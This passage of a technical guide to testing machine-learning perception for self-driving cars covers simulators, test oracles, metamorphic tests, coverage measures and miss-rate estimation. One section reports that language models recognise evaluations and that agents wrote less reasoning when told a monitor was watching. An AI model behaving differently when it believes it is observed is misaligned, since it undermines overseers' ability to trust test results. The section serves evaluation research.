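| Camera network, harder track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, harder track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
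| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

In the simulator, the camera network failed on a track that it handled in reality and succeeded in a room where it always failed in reality. To find the cause of the depth-sensor system's failures, the team gave that system the true obstacle positions. It then completed all its runs, real and simulated, which showed that the fault was in perception and that the simulator had not revealed it.

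The samples are small. If there were no difference, a split as uneven as 4 failures in 8 against none in 8 would occur about 1 time in 13, and one as uneven as 5 in 5 against none in 5 only 1 time in 126. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data matched reality best, which makes it an attractive compromise, but these obstacles stood still in a well-controlled room. Adding a virtual wheelchair user to data from a rainy street would also require realistic reflections and raindrops.

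Good simulation results may not apply to the car that goes on sale, because developers often compress the model to fit the car's computer. *In the Driver's Seat* reports that practitioners repeated their simulation tests after compression.

### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. In a simulated scene, the tester knows exactly where a wheelchair user is, but most recordings must be labelled before anyone knows. Some tasks also have no single correct answer. For example, a car can take a bend safely at several steering angles. The difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct is called the test oracle problem, and there are several ways to deal with it.

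The most common is to ask several people. Their agreement needs measuring, because people who guess will also agree some of the time:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *AutoMT* (2025), people rated the realism of 118 artificially altered driving tests. They rated 64.5 percent above neutral, but their agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa, was only 0.27, about a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement. One person's rating of a test would therefore be weak evidence of its realism. Some raters complained that the videos were blurry and unnaturally smooth.

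A reference system can replace human judgement where the answer is a measurement. In the indoor experiments, infrared cameras tracked the vehicle and obstacles, with an average error of 0.4 millimetres when checked against a known distance. Timing matters more at road speed. At 50 km/h, a 50-millisecond difference between the clocks on the car and the tracking equipment makes the measured distance wrong by 0.7 metres. A careful tester would therefore require a report before 28 metres on the wet track, so that a measurement error cannot turn a failure into a pass.

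*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists two further options. One is to write safety properties as explicit rules, such as that a reported pedestrian must not disappear while still in plain view. The other is to run several systems on the same input and compare their outputs. If two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weak evidence that both are right if they learned from similar data, because the same cases, such as a wheelchair at night, may be missing from both training sets.

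### Metamorphic relations and DeepTest

Sometimes a tester does not know the correct output but does know how it should change. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. Without knowing the sine of 0.7, a programmer can still check that sin(−0.7) equals −sin(0.7), and that adding 2π to the input leaves the result unchanged. In general:

output for the changed input = known change applied to the output for the original input

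A metamorphic relation describes how a model's output should change when its input is changed in a known way. If a tester mirrors an image 640 pixels wide, a pedestrian box that ran from pixel 100 to pixel 140 should now run from 500 to 540, and the tester can check this without labelling either image. CheckList's invariance tests are the special case in which the output should stay the same. But a detector that misses the pedestrian in both versions of an image also satisfies the relation, so these tests can supplement labelled tests but not replace them.

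The best-known early application to driving is *DeepTest* (2017). It took three networks that had placed well in a public competition to predict steering angles, and altered road images by blurring, rotating or brightening them, or by adding rain and fog with photo-editing filters. The steering angle should barely change, but demanding an identical angle would produce many false alarms. DeepTest therefore allowed some error:

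(human driver's angle − predicted angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × the network's mean squared error on the original images

The choice of λ largely determined the number of reported failures:

| λ | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

With λ set to 5, the tool reported 6,339 failures across all types of change. Its developers reviewed them and judged only 130 to be false alarms, although they described this check as subjective. Nearly two thirds of the failures came from a single network in fog, so the total is a poor measure of the number of separate faults.

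The tolerance is the weak point. It is a multiple of the network's own error, so a less accurate network gets an easier test. It also allows large errors. The paper gives one network a mean squared error of 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so a λ of 5 allows an error of nearly 14 degrees. A safety test should base its tolerance on what the car can safely do, as the 27-metre limit does.

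Relations also need limits. Light fog should not change whether a detector reports a pedestrian 30 metres away, but in thick fog the pedestrian may be invisible to any camera. Before looking at the results, the tester has to state how much fog the relation covers.

### Setting pass criteria

For a single run of test 7, the detector passes if it reports the wheelchair user before the car is within 27 metres and keeps reporting them until they are clear. The tester should record the distance as well as the verdict. With the braking figures assumed earlier, a report at 25 metres leads to an impact at about 13 km/h, and one at 20 metres to an impact at about 28 km/h. Twenty reports at 28 metres would all pass, but with only one metre to spare.

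Some simulators give different results for identical runs, so before varying a run, the tester should repeat it exactly several times to see how much of the variation comes from the simulator. If the detector causes the variation, a scene that it sometimes fails counts as a failure, because a car on the road meets each situation only once.

When a test is repeated with variations, the number of runs affects how likely an unreliable detector is to pass. If the rule allows no late reports in 20 runs, a detector that is late in 10 percent of such runs still has a 12 percent chance of passing. With 29 runs, its chance of passing falls below 5 percent.

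A large group of simulated variants may need a rule that tolerates a few failures, because otherwise one odd rendering could fail the whole group. For 200 variants of test 7, the team might allow two late reports if they involve different chair types and different rain levels, and if neither would lead to an impact above 15 km/h. Engineers should still investigate any late report that the rule allows. The team has to write the rule down before the first run.

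### Telling a model failure from a faulty test

A detector may fail a test because the input or the expected result is wrong. People should inspect the input without knowing whether the detector passed. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), raters judge whether a generated image still matches its label, with "unsure" as an allowed answer, and separately how realistic it looks. Both judgements are necessary because a cartoon of a pedestrian, for example, is recognisable but is not a fair test of the detector.

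Some studies instead measure how much the pixel values differ from the original, which is one of the validity checks described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). This is a poor substitute for looking at the image, because the label stays correct when light fog changes almost every pixel but becomes wrong when a distant child is erased, which changes very few.

A control helps to catch faults that people cannot see. The tester uses the same method to produce an easy scene, such as an adult crossing in daylight. If the detector also misses the adult, although it finds such people in real recordings, the production method is probably the cause. Test 14 was the control for the edited kerbs.

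Inspectors should check the tests a model passes as well as those it fails. For example, a simulated wheelchair user who glows slightly against the background makes the test too easy, and a team that examines only misses will not notice the flaw. If a test is faulty, the team should mark it invalid, repair it and run it again, keeping the original result on record.

### Test 7 by simulation and on a track

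Suppose the team first simulates test 7 in 200 variants, which takes one night. The detector reports the wheelchair user late in 14 of them, so the group fails. Before concluding that the detector is at fault, the team stages 20 of the variants on a closed track, 10 that failed in simulation and 10 that passed. It uses a dummy in a wheelchair on a moving platform, and sprinklers for rain.

| | Late on the track | In time on the track |
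|---|---|---|
| Late in simulation | 3 | 7 |
| In time in simulation | 2 | 8 |

On the track, the detector was late in 3 of the 10 variants that had failed in simulation and in 2 of the 10 that had passed. On this evidence, the simulator barely predicts which scenes are difficult. The seven failures that occurred only in simulation might come from simulated raindrops that are too thick, and the two that occurred only on the track might come from headlight glare on a wet road, which the simulator does not reproduce. After correcting the simulator, the team needs a new set of paired runs, because a simulator adjusted to match the first 20 will agree with them.

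The detector still fails test 7, because it was late five times on the track with a real camera. The team deliberately chose half the variants from simulated failures, so five in 20 is not an estimate of how often the detector would be late. The track test also needs a dry-day control with the same dummy. If the detector reports the dummy in time on a dry day, the dummy probably looks enough like a person, though sprinklers may still differ from natural rain.

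### Language models that recognise a test

Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an unusually tidy scenario or an obvious temptation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes how several properties that make such models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an account of the results in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

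A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and can believe it without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has published little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Awareness does seem to have some effect. In its own behavioural audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

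When a model recognises that it is being tested, this mostly weakens the evidence from passes. In earlier tests of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test. Failures still need investigating, although a model that thinks the scenario isn't real might act more recklessly than it would in use.

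One remedy is to make the tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that imitates real deployment. Another is to measure the effect with pairs of tests, as with the kerbs, by running the same task with and without obvious signs of an evaluation. The team cannot just compare runs in which the model considered that it might be under evaluation with runs in which it did not, because it did so in 96 percent of runs, which leaves very few for comparison.

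## Measuring what the tests cover

The invented detector now has 15 numbered tests, and the team measures their coverage to find out what they leave out:

coverage = members of the set that at least one test exercises ÷ all members of the set

Coverage depends on the set the tests are measured against, so a claim of "100 percent coverage" is uninformative unless the team names the set. The 15 tests cover both requirements (100 percent) but only 10 of the 16 values in the table of conditions (63 percent). No test has a child, fog, snow or a mostly hidden pedestrian, and none specifies whether the background is plain or cluttered.

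A test also counts whether the detector passes it or not. A detector could fail every test in a set with full coverage.

### Requirements, hazards and single conditions

Requirement coverage is the fraction of requirements that have at least one test. It is useful for finding requirements that everyone forgot to test. It is a weak measure for a broad requirement such as R1, because a single test with an adult at noon would count as covering it.

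Hazard coverage applies the same formula to a list of hazards or triggering conditions. By this measure, the KITTI street scenes covered 26 percent of the relevant CV-HAZOP entries.

For single conditions, the tester counts the values of each, such as three for light and four for weather. Four well-chosen tests could cover all 16 values, because no condition has more than four, but they would reveal little about how the conditions act together.

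### Pairs and larger combinations

Testing every full combination soon becomes impossible. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give an example with 20 conditions of three values each. There are about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs of values and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for the triples, apparently a slip.) A tester can therefore aim to cover every combination of a fixed number of values, t. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the measure:

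t-way coverage = t-way combinations that appear in the set ÷ t-way combinations that are possible

The invented detector has 288 full combinations. To count the pairs, the tester multiplies the numbers of values for every two conditions and adds the results:

12 + 12 + 9 + 6 + 16 + 12 + 8 + 12 + 8 + 6 = 101

Each test contains ten pairs but only one of the 16 pairs formed by weather and pedestrian type, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. The following 16 tests, one per cell, reach that minimum.

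| | Adult | Child | Wheelchair user | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day, fully visible, plain | Night, mostly hidden, cluttered | Night, fully visible, plain | Dusk, partly hidden, cluttered |
| Rain | Night, partly hidden, plain | Day, fully visible, cluttered | Dusk, mostly hidden, plain | Night, fully visible, cluttered |
| Fog | Night, mostly hidden, cluttered | Dusk, fully visible, plain | Day, partly hidden, cluttered | Night, fully visible, plain |
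| Snow | Dusk, fully visible, cluttered | Night, partly hidden, plain | Night, fully visible, cluttered | Day, mostly hidden, plain |

Half of these 16 tests take place at night. The set includes a child at night, a child in rain, and rain at night, but no child at night in rain. In the earlier example, the detector missed 8 percent of children in those conditions. The set also lacks a wheelchair user at night in rain, the subject of test 7. The 16 tests cover 150 of the 314 possible triples, or 48 percent. Covering all the triples would take at least 48 tests, because light, weather and pedestrian type alone have 48 combinations.

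Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of real software in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90 percent of failures. Those studies are weak evidence about a network that learned its behaviour from images. The same paper warns that a detector may be sensitive to a particular combination of properties in a scene because of its training data or structure.

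Cheng and colleagues' own measure, k-projection coverage, also looks at combinations of a fixed number of values, k, but lets experts demand more tests for some of them. Each value has a weight, and the number of tests required for a combination is the product of its weights:

k-projection coverage = sum of the tests found, up to the number required for each combination ÷ sum of the tests required

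Suppose the team gives night and child a weight of 3, rain a weight of 2, and everything else a weight of 1. A child at night then requires nine tests, night with rain requires six, and an adult by day requires one. Extra tests of adults by day do not make up for missing tests of children at night, because each combination counts only up to its own requirement. With these weights, the pairs require a total of 171 and the 16 tests supply 123, so coverage falls from 100 to 72 percent. If every weight is 1, k-projection coverage equals t-way coverage.

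### Situations and the changes between them

Engineers also arrange the circumstances around a system in a grid, where each cell is one situation:

situation coverage = possible cells with at least one test ÷ possible cells

For the invented detector, a grid of all five conditions has 288 cells, and the 16 tests fill 5.6 percent of them. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) describes a method that uses smaller grids. The method starts from factors that degrade a sensor's data, groups them by type, and combines their states only within each type. It then removes contradictory combinations.

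An ordinary grid of situations does not cover the changes between them. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) criticises earlier work for ignoring how a robot may behave when one situation abruptly becomes another, and for not giving the probability that a situation is safe. The paper combines a grid with data on the system's behaviour, then uses probabilistic model checking to calculate how likely the modelled system is to meet a requirement.

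The criticism matters for pedestrians. A child who runs out from behind a parked car goes from mostly hidden to fully visible in about a second. Two tests, one with a child who stays mostly hidden and one with a child who stays fully visible, would fill both cells without testing that change. The team can also list the changes and measure how many the tests cover. Three levels of occlusion allow six changes from one level to another, and three levels of light allow six more, including the sudden change from dark to bright at the end of a tunnel.

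### Regions of the data

All these measures depend on a list of conditions that somebody wrote. Software can instead divide the images into regions by similarity:

region coverage = regions containing at least one test ÷ all regions

The regions may capture differences that no expert thought of, but an engineer who finds an empty region may not know what kind of scene belongs there.

A test set can also cover every region with very few tests. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) tried a clustering method on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The method found 40 clusters, so one image from each was enough to cover them all. Forty images may represent the variety in the collection, but they are far too few to measure a low miss rate.

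A tester can also compare two data sets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure based on the combinations that one set contains and the other lacks:

set-difference coverage = t-way combinations in A but not in B ÷ t-way combinations in A

If A is a set of recordings from the road and B is the training data, a high figure is a warning that the detector will encounter many combinations missing from the training data. If A is the test set, a high figure means that the tests include many such combinations.

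### From code coverage to neuron coverage

In ordinary software, statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, such as the true and false results of "if speed is over 50". A low figure for either means that much of the code is untested.

Code coverage measures reveal little about a trained network. Processing almost any image runs the same statements in every layer, so one photograph can produce nearly full statement coverage. The network stores what it has learned in its numerical parameters, and the code that multiplies and adds them is the same whether the network is good or useless.

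A stricter measure from safety-critical software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Cheng and colleagues argue that it does not transfer well to neural networks either. Some networks use smooth functions with no branches, which makes full coverage trivial. Others use functions that switch each neuron on or off, which creates far too many on-off patterns to test.

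*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. The idea was that tests which activate more of a network's neurons explore more of its behaviour:

neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67 percent with a threshold of 0 and 17 percent with a threshold of 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. *DeepXplore* reports that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons.

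Researchers have since proposed many refinements. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that calculates neuron coverage and the first five measures below.

| Measure | What the tester counts | What a test must do to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | k sections of each neuron's range of activations in training | Produce an activation in that section |
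| Boundary coverage | The regions above and below each neuron's training range | Produce an activation in that region |
| Strong activation coverage | Only the regions above the training range | Produce an activation in that region |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons | Make the neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
| Measures inspired by MC/DC | Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers | Show, together with another test, that a change in the first neuron independently changes the second |
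| Surprise coverage | Bands of distance from the training data, measured by activations | Fall within that band |

The team has to recalculate all of these measures whenever it retrains the detector. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this is a burden when developers retrain often. They recommend combining such measures with others that do not depend on the network's structure.

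### Does higher neuron coverage mean that tests find more faults?

Early studies seemed to show that tests with high neuron coverage found more faults. The tools that raised coverage also searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that this search, rather than the higher coverage, had probably found the faults.

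Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the link on a larger scale. They modified two standard attack methods to also reward more varied neuron activity, and used them to generate 2,095 test suites for eight models. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and successful attacks, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. This is good historical evidence against generating tests just to raise neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about tests that people choose for other reasons, because the experiment deliberately raised coverage.

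Later work has not supported the original idea. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists 19 empirical studies published between 2019 and 2025 and describes the evidence linking coverage to model quality as generally discouraging. It also describes a 2024 study in which Yan and colleagues compared test suites of the same size with different proportions of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but measures based on neuron outputs did not. When the researchers instead varied the number of classes in the suites, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with variety, but surprise coverage had little connection with it. A team that uses only one of these measures could therefore miss either a lack of variety or a lack of difficult inputs.

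In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether coverage reflects errors, using language models. For classification, they measured coverage on 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 altered versions that the model still got right or 5,000 that it got wrong. If coverage reflects errors, adding the misclassified versions should raise it much more.

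The harmful alterations raised coverage barely more than the harmless ones. For one family of models, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 percentage points with the harmful alterations and 19.3 points with the harmless ones. The average difference over all the measures and models was about 0.3 points. Several of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester. Nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new text, whether or not it caused errors.

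Coverage had a more modest use in the same experiments. It reflected how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 settings and how evenly they represented the classes in 30 of 33. Even this use is limited, because with a low threshold BERT reached 100 percent neuron coverage on the original texts alone, so no further test could raise the figure.

Kim and colleagues question a newer measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), which avoids thresholds by measuring how much the activations vary. They argue that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. NLC in its basic form fails the first condition. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers tried to solve this by ignoring any test that lowers the score,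 but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4 percent below the highest. NLC has no maximum either, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

They also argue that better coverage is not the same as better fault detection. A test set of rare, difficult cases may find many faults but cover little ordinary behaviour. In one experiment, they created 101 deliberately faulty versions of a model. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Slightly altered images that had not changed the original model's answers exposed 46, although researchers had treated such images as weak tests because they caused no errors.

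For the invented detector, low neuron coverage is a reason to check whether the tests are too alike, but high coverage is poor evidence that they would find its faults. Neuron coverage did well on the steering models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but only for choosing which images to label. That result does not establish that a test set with high coverage is sufficient.

### Reaching 100 percent without testing enough

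The easiest way to get a high figure is to leave a difficult condition off the list, as happened with fog in the railway study. Suppose everyone in the 16 pairwise tests wears dark clothing. Clothing is not one of the five conditions, so pair coverage is 100 percent. After reading about the IIHS trials, the team adds clothing as a sixth condition, with the values dark, light and reflective. This creates 48 new pairs, and the tests cover only the 16 with dark clothing. Coverage from the same tests falls to 117 of 149 pairs, or 79 percent.

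Coarse classes have a similar effect. "Rain" includes drizzle and downpours, and "night" includes a floodlit junction and an unlit lane. If every rainy test uses drizzle, rain counts as covered even though heavy rain is untested. Splitting the class reveals the gap but raises the minimum number of pairwise tests from 16 to 20. Experts should split a class when they have a reason to expect different behaviour within it. For example, a detector may pass in drizzle but detect people later as the rain gets heavier.

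Sahu and Carlan note that a single data point can satisfy k-projection coverage for a critical scenario, and even with good classes that data point may be an easy one. For a wheelchair user at night in rain, it might show someone under a street lamp, 15 metres away. Higher weights would require more examples, but these could all be just as easy. The team should therefore also state how difficult the examples must be, for instance by requiring an unlit street and a first view of the person at 40 metres.

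Impossible combinations can distort the coverage figure in either direction. If the team adds glare from a low sun to its conditions, it will never find that glare at night in an ordinary town. Counting the combination keeps coverage below 100 percent. A tester might then fill the gap with a computer-generated image of the impossible scene, which would inflate the figure. Cheng and colleagues let experts write rules to exclude such combinations. In a small example, one rule cuts the number of combinations from 27 to 21, which raises coverage from 11 to 14 percent with the same data.

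A team can easily use the same rules to raise its score by excluding cases that are possible but rare and awkward to stage, such as a wheelchair user in snow. Each exclusion needs a written reason, and someone other than the tester should check it.

### How much coverage is enough?

Nobody has shown that a particular level of coverage makes a learned component safe. Coverage of a network's internals is only weakly linked to errors, which is a strong objection to any universal target. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, there is also no agreed way to evaluate these measures. When coverage is measured against a list of conditions, 90 percent of one team's list may represent much less testing than 60 percent of another's, and the missing 10 percent could contain the most dangerous situation.

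One reply is that a threshold need not be universal. The Safety Critical Systems Club deliberately uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in its guidance, and expects users to explain and justify what those words mean for their own system. Kim and colleagues observe that developers of ordinary software also seldom reach full coverage, because some goals are impossible or not worth the effort, but can still aim for meaningful targets.

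The team might justify the following targets for the invented detector:

- Every requirement has a test, and so does every hazard that could cause serious injury.
- The tests cover all 101 pairs.
- At night, the tests cover every combination of weather and pedestrian type, because darkness leaves the camera least to work with and the training data has the largest gaps there.

The 16 pairwise tests already include eight of the 16 night-time combinations. Adding the other eight, which include the child and the wheelchair user in rain, would bring the total to 24 tests. An assessor can dispute the choice of night or ask why the tests don't also cover every combination with occlusion, which is more useful than arguing about whether 90 percent is a good number.

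This reply justifies a minimum amount of testing for one system. It does not show that a detector that passes the 24 tests misses fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000, so the original objection still applies to anyone who treats a coverage figure as proof of safety. Sahu and Carlan concede that trust in a measure and its target value currently has to come from experiments on a variety of data sets.

A team can run such an experiment on its own detector. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how they respond to real or planted faults, using a series of test sets, each containing the one before. The team could train several faulty detectors, including one with no wheelchair users at night in its training data and another with pedestrians in fog labelled as background. It would then run the 16 pairwise tests, the 24 tests, and a larger set that covers all the triples. If the 24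 tests expose faults that the 16 miss, and the larger set exposes no more, the team has some evidence for its target, but only for the kinds of fault it planted.

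## Combining constructed tests with held-out data and acting on failures

The invented detector must miss no more than 1 encounter in 1,000, and no coverage figure can establish that it does. A claim about a rate needs a random sample of encounters from real use. If the true miss rate is p, then for n independent encounters:

chance of seeing no miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 1,000, this chance falls below 5 percent once n reaches 2,995. A team that sees no misses in 2,995 random encounters can therefore claim a rate under 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. With one miss, it needs about 4,740 encounters. The 16 misses in 20,000 from the earlier example are a rate of 0.8 in 1,000, but the upper 95 percent limit is about 1.2 in 1,000, so the team cannot make the claim. It could have made the claim with 12 or fewer misses.

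A larger sample that allows some misses is sometimes a better choice than the smallest sample, which allows none. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.4 in 1,000 is well within the target, but it has only a 30 percent chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. It has a 94 percent chance of missing at most 12 in 20,000.

These calculations assume that the sample is representative, that developers have not used it, and that its labels are correct. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate what happens when some of these assumptions fail. In their invented example, a component must miss no more than 0.2 percent of stop signs, at 99.99 percent confidence. To meet this requirement on 100,000 perfectly labelled images, it must miss fewer than 149. If 0.1 percent of the labels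 are wrong, it must miss fewer than 64, because they assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss.

They treat use outside the intended conditions as strictly. Nobody can take a representative sample of everything outside those conditions, so they count all such use as failure. If it makes up 0.05 percent of total use, the tests have to support a miss rate of about 0.15 percent instead of 0.2. They can relax this limit if a monitor catches some of the misses while the car is driving, but only as far as tests of the monitor justify.

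### A rare stratum with many misses

Suppose one stratum makes up 0.1 percent of encounters and the detector misses half of those. These misses amount to 0.5 per 1,000 encounters, which is half the allowance. A random sample of 3,000 encounters would include about three from this stratum. It would contain no misses from the stratum 22 percent of the time and exactly one a third of the time, and one miss is too few to reveal a pattern.

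Thirty independent constructed tests of the same stratum would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the detector has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing them all.

The failure rate on a constructed test set depends on which tests the team chose to write, so it is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road. If the detector fails 6 of 24 tests, its failure rate on the set is 25 percent. Adding ten easy tests that it passes would lower the rate to 18 percent without any change to the detector.

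Passing constructed tests is still useful evidence. If the detector passes all 30, the upper 95 percent limit on its miss rate in that stratum is 9.5 percent. That limit would be far too high for the whole detector, but the stratum is so rare that even a 9.5 percent miss rate there would add less than 0.1 missed encounters per 1,000. The calculation is only valid if the 30 tests vary as much as real encounters in the stratum do, so passing 30 easy tests would be very weak evidence.

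### The stratified estimate

To combine the two kinds of evidence, the team estimates a miss rate for each stratum and weights it by how often the stratum occurs:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of encounters × miss rate) over all strata

Suppose the team follows up test 7 with 40 new track runs, choosing the street layouts, wheelchairs and rain levels at random from a list of what occurs in the towns where the car will be sold. The team cannot use the earlier 20 runs here because half of them came from simulated failures. The detector is late in 10 of the 40 new runs.

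| Stratum | Share of encounters | Tested | Missed | Miss rate | Contribution per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user, night, rain | 0.02% | 40 constructed | 10 | 25% | 0.05 |
| Child, night, rain | 0.5% | 100 held-out | 8 | 8% | 0.40 |
| All others | 99.48% | 19,900 held-out | 8 | 0.04% | 0.40 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 0.85 |

Pooling the results would give 26 misses in 20,040 tests, or 1.3 in 1,000. This estimate is too high because wheelchair users at night in rain are ten times as common in the pooled tests as on the road.

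The estimate of 0.85 is within the target, but it is uncertain. If the shares are known exactly:

variance = sum of (share² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ number tested)

This gives an upper 95 percent limit of roughly 1.2 in 1,000, so the team still cannot claim to meet the target. Nearly half of the variance comes from the 100 encounters with children. Testing 400 more of these would help, but finding that many in ordinary driving would take about 80,000 encounters, which is a good reason to stage them.

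The shares are often the weakest part of the estimate. Suppose the 0.02 percent comes from a survey of 10,000 encounters that included two wheelchair users at night in rain. The true share could easily be three times as high. The same error in the children's share would matter much more, because children contribute eight times as much to the total.

Artificial inputs are another weakness. The 25 percent miss rate applies to a dummy under sprinklers, and the rate for real people in real rain could be higher or lower. The formula has no term for this difference, so the confidence limit does not include it. The team has to compare staged and real scenes where it can, and repeat the calculation with a higher miss rate to see whether the conclusion changes.

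Tests can also depend on each other. If the team makes its 40 runs on four evenings, ten per evening, the runs from one evening share the same weather and perhaps the same badly aimed headlight. A standard correction is:

effective number of tests = number of tests ÷ (1 + (tests per group − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if results from the same evening are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always identical. At 0.5, the 40 runs provide about as much information as seven independent runs. The same correction applies to held-out data when many encounters come from one street or one drive.

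### Three methods for estimating the overall rate

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate this sum for real components. The methods differ mainly in how they define the strata and choose the tests.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish between tests meant to find faults and tests meant to assess reliability. Their method is for assessing reliability, and has four steps:

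1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from collected data how often real inputs fall into each cell.
3. Give the model random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate, add the results, and carry the uncertainty in both through to the total.

In a simple example, a model classified points in a square that the method had divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30 percent. Weighting the cells by how often real inputs fell in them raised it to 0.49 percent, because those inputs were most common near the boundary between classes, where the model made its mistakes. The paper gives an upper confidence limit that also rounds to 0.49 percent, which looks too low. The paper's formula and printed variance give about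 0.9 percent, so either the variance is mislabelled or the calculation omitted a square root.

Photographs would need far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a short list of numbers, estimate frequencies from those lists, and test a random sample of small regions around known images. This examines the model much more closely than one test per image, but the assessment still leaves out situations that the collected images don't cover.

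If a cell contains no labelled example, the simpler version of the method takes the model's most common answer there as the correct one. A detector that consistently missed wheelchair users in such a cell would therefore appear to make no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when a model performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more examples. Expert-constructed tests could also cover these cells, since their expected results do not come from the model.

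Bayesian safety validation selects tests deliberately, then corrects for that selection when estimating the probability of failure. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied it to a neural network that finds runways in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network did not detect the runway.

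The method fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, to predict where the network will fail. Each round adds three tests: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failures. The search favours conditions that are common in real approaches, though less strongly over time for the first two kinds of test. At the end, the fitted model predicts success or failure at every point on a grid of 250,000 combinations of angle and distance:

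failure probability = total frequency of the points predicted to fail ÷ total frequency of all points

After 333 rounds, the network had failed 571 of 999 tests, or 57 percent. Its estimated failure probability in operation was 0.58 percent, so random sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests.

Moss and colleagues could not check the 0.58 percent figure because nobody knows the true rate. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within about 4 percent of the true value, and usually much closer. They also tried leaving out parts of the search on one of those problems, with only 90 tests each time. Testing only near the predicted boundary gave an error of 94 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the full search, probably because it refined one region of failures and missed the other. An expert who keeps writing variations of the first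 failure could miss other failures in the same way.

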